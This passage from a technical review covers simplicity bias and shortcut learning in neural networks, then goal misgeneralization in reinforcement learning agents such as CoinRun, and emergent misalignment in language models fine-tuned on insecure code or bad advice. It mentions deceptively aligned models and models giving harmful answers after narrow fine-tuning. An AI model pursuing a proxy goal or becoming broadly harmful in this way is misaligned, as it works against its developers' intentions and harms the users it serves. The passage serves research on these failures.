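So x₁ is a linear feature and x₂ is a slab with three bands. The network has one hidden layer of k units:

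f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that hidden unit j gives to input i. The output weights vⱼ are fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the wᵢⱼ. Theorem 1 states that, with high probability, after one pass through the data the network makes almost no errors on new examples, and its weights satisfy

|w₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√k and |w₂ⱼ| = O(1 / (√(dk) · log d))

The O means "at most a constant times". Ignoring logarithmic factors, the linear weight is therefore at least about √d times the slab weight, or roughly 100 times with d = 10,000 inputs. The slab weights hardly change from their random starting values.

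The network uses only x₁ because of how the examples change its weights. The value of x₁ always has the same sign as the label, so all examples push w₁ⱼ in the same direction, and it grows by about the same amount at every step. Positive examples with x₂ = +1 and those with x₂ = −1 push w₂ⱼ in opposite directions, so their effects nearly cancel. Negative examples don't change w₂ⱼ because their x₂ is zero. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes the difference as steady growth for the simple feature and fluctuation for the complex one.

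A hidden unit could start to learn the slab if it responded more to one side than to the other. But the proof shows that the slab weight grows by at most a constant factor before the linear weight has almost fitted the data. By then the loss is close to zero, so the slab weight has little error left to correct.

The theorem covers only this dataset and assumes one hidden layer, fixed output weights, small random starting weights, the hinge loss and at least on the order of d² examples. The number of hidden units can be much larger than d, though, so limited capacity does not explain why the network ignores the slab.

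### The missing margin

The result surprised researchers partly because of an earlier theory about margins. A classifier's *margin* is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example. Earlier work had proved that linear networks trained by SGD on linearly separable data converge to the classifier with the largest margin. This could explain why networks generalize well, since a boundary far from every training example should also classify slightly different examples correctly.

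A network with the largest possible margin would use every feature. To change the answer of a classifier that averages d equally good features, an attacker has to alter a number of features that grows with d, so the margin grows roughly as √d. The margin of a classifier that uses one feature stays the same however many others are available. Shah and colleagues found that their networks used only the simplest feature, and that small changes to it were enough to defeat them. They computed a single perturbation that ruined DenseNet121's performance when added to the joined images, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit.

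Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a result that largely resolves this conflict. They studied networks with infinitely many hidden units, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. An earlier theorem by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach covers the same kind of network. It shows that if training converges, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier, but with a different kind of margin:

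margin = min y · f(x), taken over all examples (x, y)

The margin here is the smallest score that the network gives to a correct answer, with the overall size of its parameters held fixed. Morwani and colleagues proved that, for their data, the classifier with the largest such margin uses only the linear feature. This is probably because a single hidden unit can turn a linear feature into a large score, while a slab needs several units whose outputs partly cancel. Because this margin does not measure how far an example must move to cross the boundary, a network can maximize it even if some examples lie close to the boundary.

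Their theorem covers a much wider range of data than Theorem 1. It allows any number of features, as long as they are independent given the label. On one feature, a single cut at zero must separate the classes, with a gap of at least 1 on each side. No single cut may separate them on any other feature, but the other features must still be enough to classify every example. The initial parameters must also let the hidden units change substantially during training. Under these assumptions, the network does not use the complex features even at the end of training, so training for longer would not change this. The theorem does not prove that training converges, and it covers only networks with one hidden layer.

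Morwani and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary photographs. They froze a residual network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and trained a one-hidden-layer network on its 2,048 outputs. On a two-class task, a single direction in this 2,048-dimensional space nearly determined that network's answers. Accuracy fell only from 93.1% to 89.9% when they swapped everything except this direction between images, but fell to 49.5% when they swapped the direction itself. A new network trained with the direction removed still did well, so the rest of the space contained useful information.

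The preference was less complete here than in the artificial data. Swapping everything outside the main direction changed the network's scores by about 29% on average, while the scores hardly changed in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. It is also unclear what property of a photograph the main direction corresponds to.

### A shortcut that crowds out the right rule

In both of these theorems, the simple feature is always right. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a simple feature that sometimes fails. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two values differ:

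y = −x₁x₂

The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of x₁ and x₂. Neither value predicts the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third value, x₃, is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, whereas the XOR rule is always right.

The network has one hidden layer, like the one in Theorem 1, but SGD trains both layers, uses fresh examples at every step and minimizes the logistic loss, a standard choice. An earlier proof showed that such a network learns XOR from slightly more than d examples (d times a power of log d) when no shortcut is available. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that this much data is not enough when the shortcut is present. The network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where x₃ equals the label and 0% on the rest, which means that it follows x₃ even when x₃ is wrong.

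The proof tracks the weights through training. The weight on x₃ starts to grow exponentially almost at once. The part of the weights that computes XOR also grows, but it starts with a push that is smaller by a factor of about √d, so it falls far behind. Once the weight on x₃ is large, it holds XOR back in two ways:

- The network already classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, so they produce almost no further change in the weights.
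- A hidden unit learns about XOR mainly from examples that leave it close to the point where it switches on or off. When x₃ largely decides whether the unit is on, few examples do.

The examples that x₃ gets wrong still counteract the shortcut. But the theorem assumes that they become rare as d grows, with λ much smaller than 1/log d, so their effect is too weak to stop the shortcut from growing.

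If λ instead stays constant, the network may learn XOR later. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, the weight on x₃ rose and then fell, and several of the ten hidden units picked up XOR around step 500. The remaining units kept the shortcut, so the network contained separate parts for the two rules. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they analyzed an idealized version with one hidden unit. In that version, the weight on x₃ settles at a fixed level and the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

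R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is about 0.40 when the shortcut fails on 10% of examples and about 0.09 when it fails on 1%. It approaches zero as the failures disappear, so XOR takes longer to catch up.

When Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a noisy linear feature, the networks did not learn the better features even though the linear one failed on 5% of examples. One possible reason for the difference is that these networks saw the same 40,000 examples many times and could memorize the exceptions, which is impossible when every example is new. The seven-band slabs may also be harder to learn than XOR.

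Longer training can also make the bias stronger. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that when a network starts with very small weights, a few directions in the input determine what it does early in training, however many hidden units it has. For one class of XOR-like data, they also showed that the bias grows as the loss approaches zero, though this result depends on an assumption that they checked only by experiment. They concluded that features learned midway through training may transfer better to new conditions, and experiments on joined MNIST and CIFAR images supported this.

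### Limits of the evidence

Shah and colleagues designed their datasets so that each feature could be separated from the others, shuffled and ranked by simplicity. They conjecture that their conclusions could hold more widely. Their explanation of failures in practice depends on the further hypothesis that the spurious features in real data are simple. They also note that an unsuccessful search over training settings does not rule out a version of SGD that could avoid the problem.

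Features overlap in ordinary photographs. Changing a cow's shape to that of another animal would also alter its texture, outline or shadow, so the shuffling test has no exact equivalent for these images. The joined images also have no intended solution, so using the digit is a shortcut only if someone wants the network to recognize vehicles.

The theorems cover even simpler cases. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that theirs applies only to two-layer networks with binary inputs, trained on fresh data at every step. It also assumes only one useful feature and one spurious feature, while real data may contain many of each.

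Shah and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared small transformers with ordinary fully connected networks on features that depend on whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones. The transformers performed better with noisy labels but were worse at learning complex, highly predictive features, even with a lot of data. Paren attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

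## What decides whether the simple feature wins

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks kept using a simple feature even when a complex one was more accurate. In other experiments, networks started with the simple feature and switched to the better one when given more data. Marty and colleagues offer a formula for when the switch happens, based on the tradeoff between each rule's complexity and its fit to the data.

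### The cost of a complex rule

Suppose again that Alice is sending Bob the labels for N images. This time she first sends a complete rule for predicting the labels, then uses that rule to encode the labels in as few bits as possible. A complex rule takes more bits to send, but it may save some on every label. The average total for a rule p is

total cost = L(p) + N · [H + D(p)]

Here L(p) is the description length of rule p, H is the number of bits per label that even the best possible rule would need, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per label that p needs. H is the same for every rule, so the rule that needs the fewest bits in total is the one with the smallest L(p) + N · D(p).

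The hypothesis is that a trained network ends up with roughly the cheapest rule. SGD never computes this total, so the hypothesis needs testing. If it is right, description length matters most when there are few examples, and fit matters most when there are many. Write r for a robust rule, which keeps working when conditions change, and s for a shortcut. The two cost the same when

L_r + N · D_r = L_s + N · D_s

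and solving for N gives the crossover:

N* = (L_r − L_s) / (D_s − D_r)

The numerator is the number of extra bits needed to describe the robust rule, and the denominator is the number of bits that rule saves on each example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robust rule takes 1,500 bits to describe and the shortcut takes 500. If the robust rule saves 0.05 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description after 1,000 / 0.05 = 20,000 examples. The table compares the robust rule with this shortcut and with another 500-bit shortcut that fits the training data perfectly.

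| Training examples | Robust rule | Shortcut costing 0.05 extra bits per example | Shortcut that fits equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 bits | 550 bits | 500 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,500 bits | 1,000 bits | 500 bits |
| 20,000 | 1,500 bits | 1,500 bits | 500 bits |
| 100,000 | 1,500 bits | 5,500 bits | 500 bits |

Shah and colleagues' noisy linear feature gave no information about one example in ten, so under the formula, relying on it requires 0.1 extra bits per example, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. Their result therefore fits the theory only if a seven-band slab takes at least 4,000 bits more to learn than the linear feature, a difference they did not measure.

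### When both rules fit equally well

If the two rules fit the training data equally well, D_s − D_r is zero and there is no crossover. The shortcut in the last column keeps its 1,000-bit advantage however many examples there are. If color is the simpler rule, more blue triangles and red squares will never move a network from the color rule to the shape rule. Likewise, a deceptively aligned model would fit the training data as well as an honest one.

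To get a crossover, developers need different data, such as some red triangles. Suppose there are two classes, the robust rule is always right and the shortcut fails on a fraction λ of the examples. The excess cost of the shortcut is then

D_s = −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂(1 − λ)

If the shortcut fails on 1% of examples, this comes to about 0.08 bits per example. The robust rule would then make up for its extra 1,000 bits after about 12,400 examples, including 124 on which the shortcut fails. If the shortcut fails on only 0.1% of examples, the robust rule would need about 88,000 examples, including 88 failures. Rare counterexamples can therefore be enough to favor the robust rule, but only in a large dataset. LaBonte and Muthukumar's growth rate for XOR follows the same pattern.

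The simplest rule can also combine the shortcut with the intended rule. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined handwritten digits with photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The labels always matched the photographs, but in training one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs. A network could learn to recognize all four classes from the photographs alone, or it could use the digit to narrow the label to two classes and then check only whether the photograph showed a vehicle or an animal.

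The network learned the second rule. When Du tested it with every combination of digit and photograph, it labeled 99% of the dogs paired with the digit 1 as cats. It still told vehicles from animals 97% of the time, but chose the right class only 49% of the time. Telling vehicles from animals is also the easier task. A network trained on the photographs alone did it 98% of the time, but chose the right class only 88% of the time. So a network can use a complex feature without following the intended rule, because it may use that feature only to decide what the simple one can't.

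### Colored digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their formula on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was at least 5. Each image came from one of two environments. In the first, digits in the low class were green and those in the high class were red. In the second, the colors were reversed.

In the first scenario, a quarter of the images came from the second environment, so color predicted the label 75% of the time, while the shape of the digit predicted it perfectly. A rule based on color needs about 0.81 more bits to encode each label than one based on shape, but it is much easier to learn. Networks relied on color when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more, and the switch came at the dataset size that the formula predicted.

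The second scenario reversed the roles. The two environments were equally common, so color alone did not predict the label. Mislabeling 15% of the images limited the shape rule to 85% accuracy. But each image also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at its right edge, taken from a set of 50 patterns for each environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment, interpret the color accordingly and match every assigned label, including the incorrect ones. This rule fails in a new environment, where the patterns are unfamiliar or color relates to the label differently.

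Here the robust rule was the simpler one, so simplicity bias favored it. The networks relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate dataset sizes. With still more data, they switched to the watermarks, because these saved about 0.61 bits per label and the total saving eventually exceeded the bits needed to memorize the patterns. This suggests that a dataset can be too large or too small for a network to learn the robust rule. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data can keep a network from learning a complex but unreliable rule.

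Optimists about honesty hope for cases like the second scenario, in which the intended rule is simple and the alternatives are complex. But the intended rule is favored only while any improvement in fit from the alternatives is too small to outweigh their added complexity. If an alternative fits the data even slightly better than the intended rule, its better fit will outweigh its added complexity once there is enough data.

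To test the formula more widely, the researchers varied the noise in each feature and the number of watermark patterns, from 1 to 100 per environment. They included partly trained networks when estimating description lengths, because a rough version of the shape rule has a shorter description than a complete one. Across these settings, the predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976. They were also close in value, which a high correlation alone would not guarantee.

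This is good evidence for the formula in a small setting. The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating description lengths requires training a new network at every dataset size. Training also stopped when performance stopped improving, so the networks had less opportunity to memorize exceptions than those of Shah and colleagues. The theory covers only rules that use separate features, and it predicts a sudden switch at the crossover, but the networks shifted gradually and used both features near that point. Natural images usually have many partly predictive features, so there may be no single crossover.

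### Features that are easier to pick up

Description length in these experiments measures ease of learning, so it depends on more than the rule itself. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it.

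They varied these properties separately in artificial data. Each example has a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c, both single numbers whose signs usually match the label. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions and α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Increasing α_s makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

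An ideal classifier would also make some use of the shortcut, so using it is not in itself a bias. Hermann and colleagues had each network classify a grid of 900 points, measured whether its answers followed the shortcut or the core feature more closely, and subtracted the same score for the ideal classifier. They call the difference shortcut bias, and it runs from −1 to 1.

When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less accurate. This happened, for example, when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. The bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear rather than linear hidden units.

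The same happened in images containing a circle and a square, where the color of each shape carried one feature. A residual network favored the circle's color when the circle was larger than the square, even if the square's color predicted the label more accurately. The rule "look at the color of the circle" is no simpler to describe than "look at the color of the square", so a network can favor one feature over another for reasons unrelated to how simple the rule is to describe. This weakens the argument that training will find honesty because honesty is simple to describe.

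Hermann and colleagues also analyzed very wide networks with one hidden layer. They found no availability bias in linear networks. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, are more sensitive to the shortcut when

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c

where μ is the average distance of a feature's values from zero, and is larger for more predictive features. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time needs to be only about 24% stronger in the input to become the one the network is more sensitive to. But the formula gives only the direction of the difference, which may be tiny. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, and the proof approximates the ReLU network and assumes that the features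 vary little within each class.

A more natural test used Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird always predicted the label with 99% accuracy, while the background's accuracy varied. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy fell sharply on images where bird and background disagreed, much more than an ideal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or taking away the background's color made the network more accurate on these images. These changes made the background harder to use, so the improvement supports the idea that availability caused part of the problem.

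In real data, availability and predictivity are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that when the researchers made a shortcut a better predictor of the label, its measured availability also rose. Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the strength of each feature themselves.

### How many examples break the shortcut

The balance of the training data also matters. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for a spurious feature to get ahead early in training. In their model, the core feature always matches the label, and the spurious feature matches it in a fraction α of the examples, the majority group. (This α has nothing to do with the α_s and α_c above.) Each feature also has a strength, β_s for the spurious one and β_c for the core one.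 The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

Every example strengthens the network's use of the core feature. A majority example strengthens its use of the spurious feature by the same rule, but a minority example weakens it. The net effect on the spurious feature is therefore proportional to α − (1 − α), which gives the factor 2α − 1.

When the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of examples, it must be more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature for the network to rely on it more at first. At 75%, it must be more than twice as strong. At 50%, its effects cancel, so no strength is enough. When the spurious feature is strong enough, the network initially does worse than chance on minority examples while improving on the rest.

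This result covers only the start of training, so it doesn't establish which feature the network ends up using. It also assumes a very wide network in which separate parameters handle each feature. A more basic limitation is that Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" undefined, so the condition is circular unless someone measures strength independently of which feature the network learns first.

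Their experiments give direct evidence that the composition of a dataset can matter more than its size. They trained a network to exaggerate its reliance on easy features and used its errors to find training images without the usual shortcut. They then prioritized these images when choosing a tenth of the Waterbirds data. An ordinary network trained on this tenth got 92% of images right in the group where it did worst, compared with 81% for a network trained on all the data and 62% for one trained on a random tenth. In the crossover formula, cutting the data lowered N, but choosing more counterexamples raised the average amount the robust rule saved per example.

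### Changing the optimizer

An *optimizer* is the procedure that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters. SGD is the simplest common one. Muon is a newer one that developers have adopted for its speed, including for the language model DeepSeek-V4. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update is about the same size in every direction it changes. Weak patterns in the data therefore get updates about as large as strong ones.

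*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies how the Muon optimizer affects simplicity bias. It first considers networks without nonlinear units, where one can follow each pattern in the data separately. Ordinary gradient descent learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed, so the network never passes through the simpler solutions that use only the strongest patterns.

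They then trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel whose position indicated the digit, so the digit's shape and the pixel's position each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which feature a network relied on, they tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

With the pixel at its standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training, SGD's network still relied more on the shape and Muon's more on the pixel, even after 100 passes through the data. When the pixel was made brighter, SGD's network relied mainly on the pixel, while Muon's learned both features together and did better on digits without the pixel. The pattern was similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.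 Networks trained with Adam, another standard optimizer, could also do worse than those trained with SGD.

The usual claim that SGD's simplicity bias makes shortcuts worse is true only for some data. The experiment also shows that "simple" is ambiguous. A rule that checks which of ten positions is bright is surely shorter to state than a rule for recognizing handwritten digits, yet SGD favored the digits when the pixel was faint. The tendency that Dragutinović and colleagues call simplicity bias here is to learn the strongest pattern first, which may not be the one with the shortest description.

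Two cautions apply to the size of the effect. The comparison across brightness levels uses each network's best accuracy at any point in training, and developers could stop training at that point only if they already had images without the shortcut. The networks were also tiny compared with language models.

Losing the bias can also make a network less likely to find a rule that covers several cases. In another experiment, the same researchers trained small transformers to continue sequences that moved around a cycle of eight numbers by a fixed step. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The transformer trained with SGD handled −2 almost as well as 2, while the one trained with Muon did badly. But SGD's network also failed on −2 when the researchers used the standard loss for language models, or added layer normalization or the fully connected layers found in most transformers.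 It is unclear whether the result holds for standard transformers.

### Changing the activation function

A network's simplicity bias also depends on its *activation function*, the function (such as ReLU) that each hidden unit applies to its input. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for activation functions that suit particular tasks. They described each function by about 50 points joined by straight lines, and adjusted the points so that newly trained networks did better on validation data. They then fixed the function and trained new networks with it in the usual way.

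One task used images that each joined a digit to a photograph, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments but with ten classes. A network with ReLU units again relied on the digit. The researchers then changed only the activation function and found one that shifted the network toward the digit and another that shifted it toward the photograph.

The shift was incomplete. Networks with the function for photographs classified them less accurately than networks trained on photographs without a competing digit. With enough training, the networks with this function came to rely mainly on the digits anyway. The researchers could not have chosen the function from the ambiguous training data alone. They needed information about the intended solution, which came from validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label.

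Teney and colleagues found that the usual simplicity bias suits some tasks better than others. For ordinary image classification, their search for activation functions produced either functions much like ReLU or unfamiliar ones that did no better. On 16 tabular datasets, such as electricity records, the new activation functions closed most or all of the gap between neural networks and decision trees, often by letting the networks learn more complex functions. The best level of complexity differed between datasets.

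They conclude that simplicity bias comes from architecture choices and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. If they mean architecture alone, the claim is too strong, because Dragutinović and colleagues changed which feature a network favored by changing only the optimizer. The drift back to digits in the joined images also shows that training length matters. Still, both studies support the view that simplicity bias is not a fixed property of neural networks.

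This may seem to conflict with Shah and colleagues, who found that their networks always used the simplest feature across several optimizers and activation functions. One likely reason is that their simple features had too large an advantage for a switch between standard options to overcome. In the pixel experiment, the researchers could adjust the two features until they were closely matched, and Teney and colleagues designed activation functions specifically to favor the photographs. Ordinary changes to training should therefore matter most when two solutions are about equally easy to learn.

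### Starting from a pretrained network

Most of these experiments began with random parameters, but developers usually adapt a network that has already learned from a lot of other data. Marty and colleagues expect such pretraining to reduce the number of bits that complex rules require. In the illustrative example, the robust rule required 1,000 more bits than the shortcut. If pretraining reduced the difference to 100 bits, the crossover would come after 2,000 examples instead of 20,000.

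Pretraining could also change the outcome when both rules fit the data equally well. If it made the robust rule simpler for the network than the shortcut, the theory predicts that the network would use the robust rule from the start, without any counterexamples. But pretraining can also make shortcuts simpler, because a network that has seen millions of photographs has learned a lot about backgrounds as well as birds. The crossover depends on the difference in complexity between the two rules.

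Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were still sensitive to how available the background was in Waterbirds, so pretraining on ordinary photographs was not enough to remove this bias. Marty and colleagues did not test pretrained networks. The ImageNet result does not show what happens with other kinds of pretraining, such as a language model's, which may make an intended rule and its rivals easier to learn by very different amounts.

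## Agents that learn a simpler goal than the intended one

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's *policy*, the rule that maps each situation to an action, so that the agent collects more reward. A policy can rely on a shortcut just as an image classifier can. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows makes a single error when it mislabels a cow on a beach, but an agent whose shortcut fails may continue for hundreds of steps, skillfully avoiding obstacles on its way to something its developers never rewarded.

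In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible under new conditions. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because a competent agent can use its skills to reach bad states that an incompetent one would never reach.

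To tell the two failures apart, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing reward function R, and p(τ | d) is its probability under a fixed policy d that need not pursue anything. The prior weight of each candidate is η. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment while p_agt is larger on average than p_dev.

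The researchers calculated both quantities in a small grid. The formula gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent was pursuing a goal when it walked to the square where the goal used to be, and about 7% when it got stuck because its starting square had moved. In larger environments, a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose, and the sums quickly become infeasible to compute.

The definition concerns only behavior, so an agent can meet it without representing a goal internally or searching for ways to achieve one. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate such a search.

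### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward comes from collecting the coin. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore lead to the same behavior in every level, much as color and shape give the same label to every blue triangle and red square.

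Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

For comparison, the researchers estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, since such an agent would sometimes run into it by accident. The trained agents missed the coin less often, so it may have influenced them somewhat, but not enough to determine where they went.

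The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found another remedy. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one near the start.

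The 2% result is surprising because ignoring the coin costs so little. In the other 98% of levels, going right is a perfect way to get it, so an agent that ignored the coin could still collect at least 98% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy goal and the intended goal come apart, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let ε be how far below the best possible average return training is allowed to stop. If

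α ≤ ε

then at least one policy good enough for training to accept pursues the proxy goal everywhere. Such a policy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α.

The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they do not model inductive bias, which would decide between this policy and one that pursues the intended goal. In CoinRun, a small difference in reward outweighed most of whatever advantage "go right" had.

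In another task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose training levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. If the agent ignores the cheese, regret is highest where the cheese is far from the corner, so the agent trains on more of those levels. Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization, but in their experiments, existing versions reduced it without always eliminating it. The method also requires a correct reward in the levels where the two goals diverge.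 Developers can easily provide one for reaching the cheese, but not for honest answers to questions they cannot check.

### Is "go right" simpler than "get the coin"?

Going right seems obviously simpler than getting the coin, because an agent that only goes right doesn't need to recognize a coin and can press the same button most of the time. Langosco and colleagues say that the proxy "appears to be easier for the agent to learn", but they inferred this from what the agents did and did not measure the difficulty of either goal separately. Their explanation is therefore open to the circularity objection, because if an agent had gone for the coin, the same inference would have made "get the coin" look like the easier goal.

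A simple, direct test would compare two agents, one rewarded for reaching the end of levels that contain no coin and the other for collecting coins placed at random. If the first agent needed much less experience to do well, that would support the explanation. Scimeca and colleagues made this kind of comparison for color and shape by training networks on one cue at a time.

Even then, "easier" might not mean "simpler". Langosco and colleagues say a proxy may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features or because it is *denser*, meaning that the agent makes progress on it more often. In their example of density, an agent in a maze collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests is rewarded. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest,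 although half of them were useless. "Collect keys" is no shorter to state than "open chests", but an agent short of keys gets more frequent practice at collecting them.

It is also unclear which proxy the CoinRun agent learned. The training method uses an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. To test the actor, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The actor walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's behavior fits "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall", so anyone claiming that the proxy is simpler than the intended goal would have to specify which proxy they mean.

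Later work also suggests that the agent's learning algorithm matters. *CoinRun* (2023) used an algorithm called ACE to train an agent on levels where the coin was always on the right, then let it keep learning in the test levels without any reward information. The paper reports that the agent generalized to the correct goal. So the game itself did not always favor "go right", though this agent had the benefit of seeing the new levels.

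### Color in one maze, shape in another

Experiments on visual cues show that it is risky to infer that a goal is simpler because an agent learned it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, so color mattered more than shape.

By contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape influenced agents' choices more than color did overall. They trained agents to reach an object with a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross, and then put each agent in mazes with two objects it had not seen together. Crosses had the strongest influence and the color black the weakest.

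The two studies used different objects, mazes and networks, so they do not contradict each other. But calling the cue the agents followed "simpler" would mean that color is simpler than shape in one maze and more complex in the other.

Brown and Young's study covers 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects, with 100 trials for each pair. They gave each object A a score s_A for each agent and modeled the agent's choices as

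P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, even though training had never involved a choice between two rewarded objects. This gives some support to the idea that an agent can learn something like a stable ranking of goals from a task that requires only one goal.

Many of the agents were trained to reach one object and then another. They still valued the first object's features afterward, even if the second object had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned much less about the second object's new features. Reversing the order of training could substantially change an agent's final preferences. The easiest goal to learn therefore depends partly on what an agent already pursues.

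Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, using a few variables for how much the agent values each feature. The model also predicted preferences for kinds of training history it had not been fitted to, so its measure of a feature's salience is more than a restatement of the results. That measure still comes from behavior, though, and not from an independent test of simplicity.

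### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Language models have a much longer training history than these agents. Developers first pretrain them on huge amounts of text, then train them to be helpful and safe, and often *fine-tune* them (train them further on a smaller dataset). In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages, such as "I am bored". Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Other teams produced it by fine-tuning models on risky financial advice or bad car maintenance advice.

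A model fine-tuned on bad financial advice could learn at least two rules that fit the data. It could give harmful advice only about finance, or it could become harmful in general. One might expect the first rule to be easier to learn because it leaves most of the model's behavior unchanged.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, compared the two solutions directly. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general one. To get the narrow one, they added a penalty for changing the model's behavior outside the training domain:

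loss = (error on the harmful examples) + λ · (change in behavior elsewhere)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. So a model can learn the narrow rule, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it. The researchers then compared the solutions in two respects. *Efficiency* is how much a change of a given size to the model reduces its error on the training examples. *Stability* is how well the solution survives small disturbances to that change. The general solution did better on both, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarize the result as showing that it is much easier to achieve.

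This is better evidence than CoinRun provides, because the researchers had both solutions and could compare them by measures that do not depend on which one ordinary training produced. However, the narrow solution came from training with an additional penalty, so the two did not arise under identical conditions.

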